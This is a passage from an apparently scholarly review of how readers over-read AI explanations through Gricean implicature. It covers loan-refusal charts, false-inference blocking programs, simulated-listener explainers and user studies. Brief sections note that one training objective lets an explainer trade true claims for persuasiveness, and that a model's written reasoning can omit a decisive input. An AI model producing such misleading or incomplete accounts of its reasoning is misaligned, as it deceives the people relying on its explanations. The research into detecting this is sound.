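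Laurence Horn reduced most of the maxims to two principles: say as much as you can, and say no more than you must. Critics answer that the principles don't determine which of the two applies in a given case. "He broke a finger" suggests the finger was his own, while "He entered a house" suggests the house was not his.

Rysiew's reply is the most helpful for AI explanations because it makes the inference a matter of probability, as the Rational Speech Act model does. A researcher can then write down the alternatives and the effort each takes to produce before collecting data, and the data can show that the researcher was wrong. Saul and Green's reply suits the separate question of what a designer should take responsibility for implying.

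Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory replaces all the maxims with one principle: anyone who openly communicates implies that the message is worth the effort. They call information more relevant the more it improves a person's knowledge and the less effort it takes to process. "You have the flu" is more relevant than "You are ill" because it tells the patient more, and more relevant than "You have the flu or 29 is the square root of 843" because the longer sentence takes more effort for no gain.

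Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, describe how listeners interpret what a speaker says. They take the interpretation that comes to mind most easily, check whether it tells them the kind of thing they expected, and stop if it does. In one example, Peter offers Mary coffee and she says that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. Because he has just mentioned coffee, he quickly thinks of it as an energizing drink and concludes that she is declining. He has weaker grounds for concluding that she doesn't want tea or cola either.

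This is a good description of someone who takes a chart as advice. The applicant wants a loan, "earn more" comes to mind as soon as she sees the income bar, and she stops there. She never has to consider which other charts the lender could have sent. But the theory is hard to test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nobody has a unit for mental effort, and any remark with consequences has infinitely many. The linguist Stephen Levinson complained that the theory's explanations come after the fact, just as Grice's do.

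An experiment could still distinguish relevance theory from Grice's maxims. Some applicants could read an unrelated article about pay rises before they see the chart. Relevance theory predicts that these applicants will be more likely than others to take the income bar as advice, because the idea of earning more will come to mind more easily. Grice's maxims don't predict this, since the article has no bearing on what the lender would have said.

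### Four errors compared

The table shows whether each account would lead us to expect four findings from the studies of charts.

| Account | People read steep ICE curves as importance | Errors survive a dashboard | Errors survive a warning | People over-read easier explanations more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature | Partly | No | No | No |
| Leaky explanations | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
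| Illusion of explanatory depth | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmation bias | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Folk concepts | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Comparison with one's own explanation | No | No | No | No |
| Relevance theory | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear |

No account fully explains how people read the ICE curves. The maxim of Relation explains why people look for a ranking in them, and leakiness explains why they have to guess how to find one. Folk concepts may explain why they rank inputs by steepness. People think about causes by imagining what would have happened otherwise, so an input that could change the score a lot looks like an important cause.

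A dashboard supplies missing information but doesn't correct a wrong belief about what a curve measures. People who feel they already understand also have little reason to study the other charts. Jacovi and colleagues would expect people to revise their beliefs when they notice a contradiction, but the interviewees often didn't notice one.

A warning should cancel an implicature, so errors that persist after one would be strong evidence against implicature. The *Explanation Navigator* survey provides weaker evidence. People used a chatbot that could explain the limits of their chart, then missed about half of the out-of-scope questions for feature importance and nearly two-thirds for ICE curves. But the chatbot gave a warning only when someone asked a question that went beyond the chart, and people took the test later without the chatbot. Some may never have seen the warning they needed,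 or may have forgotten it.

The illusion of explanatory depth best explains why people over-read explanations more when they are easier to understand. Chromik and colleagues compare the illusion to the "easiness effect", in which simple science writing leads readers to underestimate how much they depend on experts. Under the maxim of Manner, speakers should be clear, but this doesn't explain why a clear chart should imply more than an obscure one. Relevance theory could predict either result, since readers of an easy chart have more effort left for drawing further conclusions but may also be satisfied sooner. Of the four findings, this one deserves the least weight because it rests on a single fair comparison.

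### How the accounts combine

A single error can involve several of these processes. Someone looking at ICE curves may assume, following the maxim of Relation, that they show what she wants to know about importance. To find the answer, she needs a theory of what the curves measure, so she guesses that a steeper curve means a more important feature. The answer makes her feel that she understands, and she later uses it to interpret the other charts.

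This makes it hard to say how much of the error is due to implicature. Suppose 90% of readers assume that the curves answer their question and, independently, 80% believe that steeper means more important. Also suppose that a note saying nobody chose the curves for this question cuts the 90% to 30%, and a lesson on what the curves measure cuts the 80% to 20%. The table shows how many readers would make the mistake if it required both beliefs, and how many would if either were enough.

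| What readers receive | Mistake requires both beliefs | Either belief is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 98% |
| The note | 24% | 86% |
| The lesson | 18% | 92% |
| Both | 6% | 44% |

If the mistake requires both beliefs, the note alone prevents two-thirds of the errors and the lesson alone prevents three-quarters. A researcher who tried only the note might then blame implicature for most of the errors, while one who tried only the lesson might blame ignorance of the method. If either belief is enough to cause the mistake, each remedy alone prevents few errors, and both researchers might wrongly reject their own account. An experiment would need all four groups (note only, lesson only, both and neither) to find out which is true.

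## Programs that predict and block false inferences

A lender could have its program predict how an applicant will misread a loan refusal and add a correction before sending it. Researchers who build programs that write ordinary sentences began working on this problem in the early 1980s and took many of their rules from Grice.

### A stricter maxim of Quality

Grice's maxims of Quality forbid speakers from saying what they believe is false. *Preventing False Inferences* (Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, 1984) applies a stricter version to programs that answer questions. If the hearer might infer something that the speaker believes is false, the speaker must also "provide further information to block it". A program's beliefs here are the facts it has stored.

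Their procedure has five steps.

1. Find the direct answer to the user's question.
2. List the general rules that the user is likely to apply to that answer.
3. Work out what she would conclude from each rule.
4. Compare each conclusion with the facts in focus, which are the ones the program is attending to when it finds the answer.
5. If a conclusion is false, add something to the answer that rules it out.

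Suppose a user asks a program whether Sam is an associate professor. He is, but he doesn't have tenure. Most associate professors do, so if the program just answered "Yes", the user would conclude that Sam has tenure. Joshi and colleagues express this inference as a default rule. If the program tells a user that *c* is a B, the user believes that most Bs are F, and nothing suggests that *c* is an exception, then she will conclude that *c* is F. To prevent the false conclusion about Sam, the program answers, "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure."

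The check covers only the facts in focus because a program can't examine every conclusion that a user might draw. Most associate professors also have doctorates. If Sam has none, but only tenure has come up in the conversation, the program will mention tenure but not the doctorate. The check adds little computation, since the program needs the facts in focus for its answer anyway. However, the program will miss some false conclusions that it could have caught by checking the rest of its database. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they still needed a more precise definition of focus.

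### Checking the loan chart

The lender's program calculates and sorts all six contributions to draw the loan applicant's two bars, so all six are in focus. Suppose its designers have also given it three rules: readers assume that an explanation names everything that counted, that changing a named cause will change the result, and that what holds in one case holds in others.

| What the applicant would conclude | Facts in focus | What the program does |
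|---|---|---|
| Nothing else counted | The other contributions were −5, −5, +3 and +2 | Adds a line about the other four inputs |
| A higher income would help | None about her score at other incomes | Adds nothing |
| Income matters most for everyone | None about other applicants | Adds nothing |

The procedure catches the completeness inference, the most serious of her three mistakes, and misses the other two. The revised maxim requires a correction only when the program has a fact that contradicts the conclusion, but over-reading also includes conclusions the program has no evidence about and some that are true.

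A wider version would cover these cases. *Living Up to Expectations*, a companion paper by Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, warns against answers that lead a user to conclude something the speaker "does not know to be true". By that standard, the program should also tell the applicant that it has not tested a higher income. The designers would still have to give the program the rule that readers take reasons as advice, because without it the program would have no reason to consider whether a higher income would help.

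The companion paper also deals with people who ask an expert for help. A student who is failing a course asks whether she can drop it, but the deadline has passed. If the program only answers no, she will probably conclude that she has no way to avoid failing, because an expert who knew of one would have mentioned it. The program should therefore add that she can, for example, switch to auditing the course. The applicant is in a similar position if the lender would approve a smaller loan. To block her false conclusion, the lender's program would have to look for ways she could get a loan, which takes far more work than checking six numbers it already has.

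Omissions have opposite effects in the two examples. The user assumes Sam has tenure because nobody said otherwise, while the student assumes there is no other way out because nobody mentioned one. A program has to predict which kind of assumption its reader will make about each thing it leaves out.

### Unwanted implicatures in words and pictures

A correction can create a new problem, since readers may look for a reason behind every extra detail. *Avoiding Unwanted Conversational Implicatures in Text and Graphics* (Marks and Reiter, 1990) describes two programs, FN for text and ANDD for graphics, designed to keep unwanted implicatures out of their output.

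Reiter's *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Conversational Implicatures* gives an example of the problem in text. Someone in a room with a single table hears "Sit by the brown wooden table." She can find the table easily, but she may wonder why its colour and material matter. If they don't, the speaker should have said "Sit by the table."

The graphics example is a diagram of a computer's disk system. *Grice for graphics* (Oberlander, 1995) describes three false inferences that a reader could draw from it. One of the queues has an outline of a different thickness from the others, so a reader will infer that it is a different kind of queue. The disks are drawn in two clusters, which suggests that they belong to two groups. One label is in a different font, which suggests that its component has a different status. These inferences are false even though all the boxes and connections are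 correct.

A program can avoid such mistakes by varying the appearance of a diagram only where the data vary. For the loan chart, this rule would exclude automatically colouring the longest bar red, because the applicant might take red to mean that this input alone had decided the outcome. But the rule covers only what the program draws, so it would allow a chart with two plain bars, from which she could still conclude that no other input counted.

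### Which rules a program can follow quickly

Reiter asked how much computing it takes to avoid false implicatures when a program has to identify an object. If the listener can see two trees, a pine and an oak, and the speaker wants her to wait by the pine, "the pine" is enough. Reiter proposed three rules that exclude other descriptions.

- **No Unnecessary Components:** leave out any property that the description can do without. "The 50-foot-high pine" suggests that there is another pine of a different height.
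- **Local Brevity:** don't use several properties where a single one would make the description shorter. "The tree that has pinecones" suggests that it isn't a real pine.
- **Lexical Preference:** use the ordinary word. "The sugar pine" suggests that the speaker wants to show off his knowledge of trees.

A description counts as free of false implicatures if it picks out the right object and no other description that does so ranks higher under any of the rules. Reiter shows that, with a few restrictions such as a limit on the length of each component, a program can find one in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

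Some stricter rules make the task NP-hard. No known method solves every NP-hard problem in polynomial time. One such rule is Full Brevity, which demands the shortest description that works. The obvious method tries every single property, then every pair, and so on. If *N* properties could help and the shortest description uses *L* of them, the program may have to check this many descriptions:

N!/(1!(N − 1)!) + N!/(2!(N − 2)!) + … + N!/(L!(N − L)!)

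If there are 10 useful properties and the shortest description needs three, there are 175 descriptions of up to that length to check. With 50 properties and a shortest description of five, there are more than two million. A modern computer could check that many, but with 300 properties and a shortest description of six, there are nearly a trillion. A lender that wanted the shortest adequate explanation from a model with 300 inputs could face a similar search.

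Avoiding unnecessary *words* is also NP-hard, which is more surprising. Suppose a child has a pumpkin in one hand and a slice of pumpkin pie in the other. "The child holding a slice of pumpkin pie" has three words too many, since "the child holding a pumpkin" would do. But a program that removes one word at a time won't reach the shorter description, because removing only "slice" leaves nonsense. A program can drop unnecessary properties one at a time, because if "the chair" identifies an object, so does "the brown chair".

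Reiter suggests that people are probably not very good at NP-hard problems, so languages are unlikely to have developed rules that require solving them. If so, a listener will not expect the shortest possible description and has no reason to infer anything from a longer one.

These results apply less well to explanations of AI systems. A program can test whether a description of a tree succeeds, because the description only has to fit that tree and no other, but a lender's program has no comparable test for whether two reasons are enough. Also, "free of false implicatures" means only that a description satisfies the three rules. Reiter did not test what listeners inferred from the descriptions.

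### The case for a loose reading of the maxims

Reiter later decided that even his three rules were too strict. In *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter (1994) compared several ways to turn the maxims into a program and recommended the simplest.

Their main evidence is how people talk. When asked to identify the bird among a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, people usually say "the white bird", although "the bird" would do. Eye-tracking experiments found that speakers start talking before they have looked at all the objects. A speaker may say "white" to exclude the black cup before noticing that "bird" would exclude both cups.

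Dale and Reiter's program works in a similar way. It goes through a fixed list of properties, such as colour and size, and adds a property to the description if it rules out at least one remaining object. It stops when only the right object is left, and it never removes a property it has added. With 20 available properties, 50 other objects and four properties in the final description, this takes about 200 steps, compared with about 4,000 for the method with three rules.

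They also argue that the looser method may mislead people less. The maxims may only approximate a more general principle, that listeners look for a hidden reason when a speaker says something unexpected. People are used to hearing "the white bird", so they infer nothing from "white". A program that trimmed every description to the minimum could sound odd and lead listeners to look for a hidden reason. On this view, a designer should find out what people normally say and copy it.

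The game with four urns supports this advice, because participants learned more from explanations citing the causes people would normally cite than from explanations citing other real causes. But copying people doesn't always produce what readers expect. Oberlander's 1998 reply, *Do the Right Thing . . . but Expect the Unexpected*, points to experiments with sentences that begin "John gave the book to Bill so". When people continued such a sentence with "he", they almost always meant John. But people who were given a finished sentence that continued with "he" read it faster when "he" meant Bill. A program that imitated the writers perfectly would therefore almost always use "he" for John, when readers expect Bill.

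Copying is even harder for AI explanations. People have heard many descriptions of birds and cups, but many loan applicants have never seen a feature-importance chart, so there may be no normal chart to copy. And a program that cites whatever a human loan officer would cite may leave out what the model used.

### Asking a language model what listeners will infer

All these programs depend on hand-written rules. A language model might be able to supply the likely inferences itself. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) presents a system designed to identify which maxim a speaker has flouted and use that to interpret the remark.

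In one test story, Betsy has been to a talent show. When a friend asks her how Alex's performance went, she replies that Alex sang a song.

1. A language model goes through a list based on Grice's maxims and judges whether the reply violates each one.
2. The system picks the most plausible violation, here that Betsy gave too little information.
3. A language model proposes four things she might have meant, given that violation.
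4. The system matches each proposal to one of four possible answers and chooses the answer with the most matches. The intended one is that the performance was dull.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this system on 120 items of their own and 20 from earlier research, and compared it with simply asking the same language model what the speaker meant. Averaged over three language models, the system's odds of choosing the intended meaning were about 2.1 times as high. The advantage came mainly from the two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, rather than from GPT-4o. All three are much weaker than the models of late 2026.

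The maxims contributed less than this suggests. Tsvilodub and colleagues also ran the system with no maxims, so it only proposed meanings and took the vote, and the odds were still about 1.8 times as high as with a direct question. When they replaced the maxims with irrelevant statements, such as a claim that the reply was relevant to building a house, the figure was about 1.7. The step that detects violations also worked badly. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it flagged almost every maxim as violated, while people flagged far fewer.

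The proposed meanings were much better, and people rated them about as natural as meanings the researchers had written. This is encouraging for the procedure of Joshi and colleagues, which depends more on listing likely conclusions than on identifying the maxim that produced them. A lender could ask a language model what an applicant might conclude from the two bars, then check each suggestion against the six contributions. But the tests used everyday conversations, and a language model that interprets Betsy well may not predict that people will wrongly take a steep ICE curve to mean that an input is important.

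### Training an explainer on a simulated listener

The other approach is to train a program to choose explanations that a listener understands. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for picture classifiers, using ideas from the Rational Speech Act model. The explanations consist of short claims such as "yellow belly: yes". One neural network, the speaker, chooses the claims. Another, the listener, reads them without seeing the picture and guesses which label the classifier gave it.

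Training looks for descriptions that make this sum as large as possible:

log P(u | x) + α log P_L(ŷ | u)

Here *u* is the description, *x* the picture and *ŷ* the classifier's label. The first term rises with the description's fidelity, which measures how many of its claims are true of the picture. The second rises with the probability the listener gives to the classifier's label. The number α sets how much the listener counts, and Teneggi and colleagues mostly used 0.2. When α is 0, the speaker is literal, meaning it ignores the listener.

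Fidelity has its own formula:

fidelity = (true claims that a feature is present + γ × true claims that a feature is absent) / number of claims

They set γ to 0.4 so that a speaker couldn't do well just by listing features a bird lacks, because the average bird picture has only about 30 of the 312 features in the vocabulary.

In each round of training, the speaker produces four descriptions of a picture, and the program ranks them by the combined score. The speaker learns to prefer the higher-ranked ones, and then the listener trains on the speaker's new descriptions. The table shows how often the listener guessed the classifier's label.

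| Pictures | Possible labels | Claims per description | Literal speaker | Speaker trained on a listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 13.5% | 52.8% |
| Everyday objects | 300 | 12 | 33.7% | 67.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | 84.6% | 98.7% |

These gains are large, though each speaker had its own listener, which had learned that speaker's habits. An earlier method reached 26.2% on the birds and 51.1% on the objects, but did better than the new one on longer descriptions.

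The sum also lets the speaker trade truth for usefulness. Suppose a description makes six claims that features are present. Replacing a true claim with a false one lowers fidelity by 1/6, but it still raises the total if it makes the listener more than 2.3 times as likely to guess the label, because 0.2 × log 2.3 is about 1/6. Teneggi and colleagues also write the ranking score without the second logarithm. In that version, the false claim would have to raise the listener's probability of guessing the label by more than 83 percentage points. On the X-rays, the literal speaker's claims were more accurate than those of the speaker trained on a listener, but there was little difference on the birds.

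### When real readers differ from the simulated one

Teneggi and colleagues also had 40 people identify birds from the descriptions. The table compares their results with those of the simulated listeners for three species. The "general" speaker could mention anything. The "adapted" speaker trained with a listener that preferred claims about heads, colours and patterns, which the researchers thought people would find easier.

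| Species | Speaker | Simulated listener correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | General | 100% | 52% |
| American goldfinch | Adapted | 96% | 79% |
| Wilson's warbler | General | 83% | 60% |
| Wilson's warbler | Adapted | 96% | 36% |
| Black-and-white warbler | General | 100% | 71% |
| Black-and-white warbler | Adapted | 87% | 94% |

For all three species, the simulated listeners' results favored the wrong speaker. A designer relying on them would have chosen the general speaker for the goldfinch and the adapted one for Wilson's warbler, but people did better with the other speaker in both cases. People also had an easier task, choosing among five species instead of 200. The exact gaps are uncertain because each human figure is based on only about 32 answers and the researchers picked species that were easy for the simulated listeners.

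The goldfinch example suggests a cause. The general speaker described a yellow bird with a black eye and a short bill, which also fits Wilson's warbler, and didn't mention the goldfinch's black wings or forehead. The simulated listener had trained on this speaker's output and could have learned which combination of claims the speaker used for goldfinches. People who had never seen the speaker's other descriptions had to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

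The same mismatch could hide a false conclusion from a lender. Suppose the lender's program adds a warning whenever a simulated applicant becomes more than 60% sure that only income counted. If the simulation assumes that applicants know the program always prints one input, the simulated applicant stays at 50% and the program adds no warning. A real applicant who reads the word "income" as a cooperative speaker's choice would become 75% sure that only income counted, but would see no warning.

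Teneggi and colleagues designed their method so that real people could replace the simulated listener, since it needs only someone's preference between pairs of descriptions. But people may prefer an explanation because it makes them feel they understand, and that feeling is often mistaken. A lender would do better to ask people what they concluded from the explanation.

### True claims that the classifier never used

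A listener can guess the classifier's label correctly and still be wrong about how the classifier reached it. The fidelity term measures whether a claim is true of the picture, not whether the classifier relied on that feature. Suppose a classifier recognises goldfinches by the garden feeders in the background. The description "yellow belly, black wings" would score high on both terms, and readers would naturally conclude that the classifier relies on plumage.

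The speaker works from the classifier's internal representation of the picture. As Teneggi and colleagues point out, if that representation contained nothing about colour, claims about colour would be random and wouldn't help the listener. This is a weak safeguard, because a network can represent colour without using it to choose a label. They also found that the trained listeners tended to do better on classes the classifier got right more often, and take this as a sign that the descriptions convey something about the classifier. But a species with a striking appearance could be easy for both the classifier and the listeners to identify. They suggest that later work could give credit only for claims about features that affect the classifier's predictions.

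For the loan applicant, guessing the label would be a poor goal even with a perfect simulated listener, because she already knows the lender refused her. Suppose a branch manager's note decided her case. A true explanation that mentions her low income and missed payments might make the listener 95% sure of a refusal. Replacing one of those reasons with the note could raise this to 100% at most, which would add only about 0.01 to the score. Training would therefore barely reward the program for mentioning the note.

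The program would have a better reason to mention the note if training rewarded the listener for predicting the model's decisions on altered applications. If an explanation left out the note, the listener would predict that the model would refuse the same application without it. The model would approve that application, so the explanation would lose points. But this works only if the designers think to include a version of the application with the note removed.

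## Explanations redesigned by the maxims, and how they tested

Designers can build a program to block the inferences they expect readers to draw, but only a test on real readers can show whether it works. Three studies ran such tests. One gave people a chatbot that explained the limits of a chart, another used Grice's maxims to rewrite advice on a health website, and the third put a warning beside counterfactual explanations.

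### A chatbot that explains what a chart can't show

Suppose someone looking at Alex's ICE curves asks which input mattered most. The chatbot in *Explanation Navigator* replies that the program drew each curve by varying one input and holding the rest fixed, so the curves can't rank the inputs. This is scope disclosure, telling the user which conclusion the explanation can't support and why. The chatbot then displays a feature-importance chart, which does rank them, and leaves the curves on screen for comparison.

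The researchers took this design from work on correcting misconceptions, not from Grice. People revise a mistaken belief more readily if they learn at the same time why it is wrong and what is right. But the design also fits Grice's maxims, because the disclosure serves as a cancellation and the second explanation satisfies Relation by answering the question.

The trial had 316 participants, most of whom knew little about AI. Half saw feature-importance charts and half saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group had only the chart and a short note, another had a chatbot limited to scope disclosure, and a third had the full chatbot. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot.

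| Questions answered correctly | Chart and note | Scope disclosure | Disclosure and second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope, feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Out-of-scope, ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Within scope, feature importance | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Random guessing would get about 28% of the out-of-scope questions right for feature importance, so people with only the chart did no better than chance. Disclosure helped, and the second explanation added 16 points for feature importance and 26 for ICE curves. Even with the full chatbot, people missed about a third of the out-of-scope questions for one chart and two-fifths for the other.

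People also did better on the questions the chart could answer. If they had improved their out-of-scope scores just by becoming suspicious and choosing "cannot tell" more often, they would have done worse on those questions. The full chatbot also raised within-scope scores for ICE curves, by 13 points.

The comparison with the chart-only groups favors the chatbots. Before using a chatbot, participants read that their goal was to identify what the chart could and could not show, and they saw sample questions much like those in the test. The chart-only groups saw neither the goal nor the sample questions, and they spent about 10 minutes on the study, compared with 16 for the chatbot groups. Some of the gain from disclosure may therefore come from practice. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer because both groups had the same preparation.

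No group received a second explanation without the disclosure. The researchers left this condition out because interviews with only nine people had suggested it would not work. So the trial shows that a second explanation adds a good deal to disclosure, but not that it needs disclosure to work. The trial also can't separate the effect of cancellation from that of teaching, because each disclosure both withdrew a conclusion and explained how the program made the chart.

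People who saw the feature importance chart with disclosure alone rated it as less detailed than people who saw the same chart without disclosure. Adding the second explanation removed this drop, and the drop did not occur with ICE curves. A designer who chose between versions by asking users whether the chart was detailed enough might have rejected the disclosure, even though it raised recognition of out-of-scope questions by 21 points.

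### Rewriting a health website

The most direct test of rewriting by the maxims used health information rather than AI explanations. In 2017 the American Diabetes Association's website listed ten "myths" about diabetes, each with a short explanation. Powell, Bian and Markman (2020), in *When intents to educate can misinform*, argue that five of these explanations were inadvertent paltering, which means unintentionally misleading people with true statements. They suspect that the association wanted to avoid blaming people with diabetes or making the recommended changes seem too hard. A lender that softens a refusal could mislead applicants in the same way.

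They revised the five explanations, keeping the content as close to the original as they could. The table describes three of them.

| Topic | What the association wrote | What it suggested | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Being overweight is a risk factor, "but" family history, ethnicity and age also play a role | Weight is not especially important | Replaced "but" with "even though", and removed a remark that most overweight people never develop type 2 diabetes |
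| Sweets | Sweets are no more "off limits" than for anyone else | People with diabetes can eat sweets freely | Began with the advice to eat very small portions on special occasions |
| Infections | Diabetes does not make "a cold or another illness" more likely | Diabetes barely affects the immune system | Removed "another illness" and moved the risk of serious complications into the first sentence |

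Of 328 people recruited online, 296 passed an attention check. They read the five claims either as myths or as questions, such as whether people with diabetes can eat sweets. With them, they saw the association's explanations, the revised explanations, or no explanations. They then judged ten statements about diabetes as true or false.

The association's explanations were worse than nothing, cutting the odds of a correct answer by nearly half. If 80% of people would otherwise judge a statement correctly, about 68% would do so after reading the original explanations. The revised explanations roughly doubled the odds compared with the originals, which would raise the figure to about 82%. The biggest difference Powell and colleagues describe concerned infections. Among people who had read the myths with the original explanations, 41% knew that diabetes weakens the immune system and makes serious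 infections more likely, compared with 76% of those who had read the revised explanations.

This is good evidence that following the maxims can repair a misleading text. Rewriting the explanations prevented harm, but people who read the revised versions with the questions did not do clearly better on the test than people who read the questions alone. Deleting the explanations would therefore have worked about as well, though a lender that has to give reasons can't do that.

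The revisions changed content as well as phrasing. They deleted the remark about overweight people, which was true but pointed away from the correct answer to one of the test statements. A writer who wanted readers to underestimate the risk could use the same techniques in reverse. Because Powell and colleagues corrected every problem at once, the results can't show which maxim mattered. Their analysis often assigns two or three maxims to a single sentence.

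### A warning about causes

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI system predicted that he earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactual explanations, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would recommend each of nine changes, from taking an advanced degree to buying the plant.

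In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than those who saw only the prediction, but did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary. The explanations specifically affected their beliefs about what would raise Tom's pay. This is over-reading, since a plant could change the system's prediction without changing what anyone earns. The maxim of relation predicts this mistake because Tom had asked how to earn more.

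The second experiment had 271 participants, some of whom also read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations were about those correlations and not about "which factors are *actually causing* higher salary". Among people who saw counterfactuals, the note reduced recommendations to about the level among people who had seen only the prediction. It had no significant effect on how well they thought the factors predicted salary. The note therefore cancelled the false conclusion without noticeably weakening the correct one.

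The experimental conditions made the note more likely to work. Participants saw a reminder of it before they answered the questions, and the note came from the experimenters asking those questions, so it hinted at the answer they wanted. An applicant who reads the note as one line at the foot of a letter may pay it less attention.

The note would also need to change for a loan application. A lender's decision depends on the score, so a counterfactual shows that a higher income would get the applicant the loan if nothing else changed, but it can't show that the applicant would then be more likely to repay it.

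### Rules that follow from the maxims

Some designers already use the maxims as instructions. *How do you Converse with an Analytical Chatbot?* (2022) derives design patterns from them for chatbots that answer questions about data. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) includes them in the prompt for a language model that turns explanations into feedback for students. The prompt also asks for two recommended actions. If the explanation contained only feature-importance scores, the model could give advice the scores don't support despite the maxims, because an instruction to be truthful doesn't specify what can be inferred from the scores. To prevent this, a rule would have to identify the false inference.

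Under the maxim of Quantity, an explanation should state how many factors it leaves out and how much they counted. None of the three studies tested this rule, so only argument supports it. The added information should correct the applicant's inference that the explanation is complete. When the contributions of all the factors add up to the gap between her score and the average, the program can always calculate the total contribution of the omitted factors. But it should give their increases and decreases separately, because these may partly cancel out, as they did in her case.

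This rule conflicts with the wish for a simple chart. *EUCA* (2021), a study of what end users want from explanations, reports that a few participants suggested hiding features below a cut-off. If the designer sets the cut-off without mentioning it, users may conclude that nothing else counted, but a user who sets it herself knows she has hidden something.

Under the maxim of quality, an explanation should show how often the system is wrong. Steyvers and colleagues came closest to testing this. They matched an explanation's wording to the model's confidence, which helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Making explanations longer did not help. With long explanations, the chance that people were more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one was only 54%, where guessing gives 50%. With explanations that only expressed uncertainty, it was 57%, not clearly different. Neither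 result shows whether publishing an error rate reduces over-reading.

Quality also applies to the explanation method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a comparison of six feature-importance methods on four tasks. The median correlation between the methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. A lender should therefore be careful about stating flatly which input mattered most. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report the assumptions behind such numbers, including the reference point. Much of that wouldn't help an applicant, but she does need to know that the lender compared her with the average applicant. Sarpong and Commey did not test the checklist on readers.

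The maxim of Relation requires an explanation to answer the user's question. If the chart can't do that, the designer should say so and add an explanation that can. In the studies covered here, this rule has the strongest support, which comes from the *Explanation Navigator* trial. The designer can also anticipate what the user expected. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) examines explanations that compare the AI's answer with the one a person would probably have given. A lender might write, "Your steady job raised your score by 3 points, but your income lowered it by 10." As its title indicates, that study was about people's decision-making skills, not over-reading.

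The form of the answer can matter too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals that gave a range of values instead of a single one. Only the ranges significantly increased people's reliance on the system compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features. Greater reliance doesn't mean people interpreted the explanation correctly, but a range could block a false inference about direction. An applicant who reads that the lender would approve her after two to four years in her job won't conclude that longer is always better.

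For Manner, designers should avoid forms that suggest a ranking or a cause the method can't support. Sorting feature-importance bars by length is fine, because the numbers support that order. Sorting ICE curves by steepness, or numbering the changes in a counterfactual, would suggest an unsupported ranking. The case for neutral layouts rests on argument alone, and they would probably not be enough, since the interviewees ranked the ICE curves by shape even though nothing in the layout suggested a ranking. Tešić and Hahn tested an added note about causes, not a different form of explanation.

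Manner also rules out vague wording. Powell and colleagues cite a doctor who told a patient with lung cancer that "things are progressing" and that chemotherapy should stop. The patient thought the treatment was going well. An applicant who reads that "factors relating to employment" affected her score is in a similar position, because she can't tell whether they helped or hurt.

### Feature labels and written reasoning

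The same rules would turn the label "names of rivers" into a short entry:

> We described this feature as "names of rivers" based on its 20 strongest examples. In 1,000 passages, it fired on 40 of the 50 that named a river and on 20 of the other 950. We have not tested how it affects the model's output.

The count of 40 out of 50 is meant to keep readers from concluding that the feature fires on every river name, and the 20 other firings are meant to keep them from concluding that it fires only on river names. The sentence about the strongest examples is there so that readers don't treat those examples as typical, and the last sentence so that they don't infer that the model uses the feature to deal with rivers. None of this has been tested, and a researcher scanning thousands of labels may read only the first three words. An auditor searching for dangerous requests needs the first count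 most, so a display with room for only one number should show that count.

Written reasoning needs a different kind of disclosure. A lender can't list everything a model failed to mention, but it can measure how often the model leaves out something important. Suppose the lender adds a manager's note to test applications and finds 20 cases in which the note changed the decision. The model's reasoning omitted the note in 6 of them, or 30%. Assume that a note is as likely as not to affect a decision, and that the model never mentions a note that had no effect. A reader who sees no mention of a note can then be 1/(1 + 0.3), or 77%, sure that no such note affected the decision. This figure applies only to manager's notes, not to misleading input names or anything else the lender didn't test.

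Readers may not make much use of such information. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants learned that an AI system lacked a crucial piece of information that they had themselves, personality fit. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Seeing the reasoning therefore increased agreement even though participants knew about the gap. Because all of them knew, the study doesn't show what would have happened without that disclosure.

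The best addition for the applicant would be to rerun the model several times with the missed payments removed from her application and report how often it still refused her. That would answer her question about the payments without relying on the model's explanation. The lender could also replace "I would refuse because" with "The model wrote these reasons before its decision", which makes a weaker claim about cause, though it is unknown whether readers notice the difference.

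### The loan refusal, rewritten

Suppose, as before, that length of employment is one of the two inputs that raised the applicant's score. A letter that follows the rules might read:

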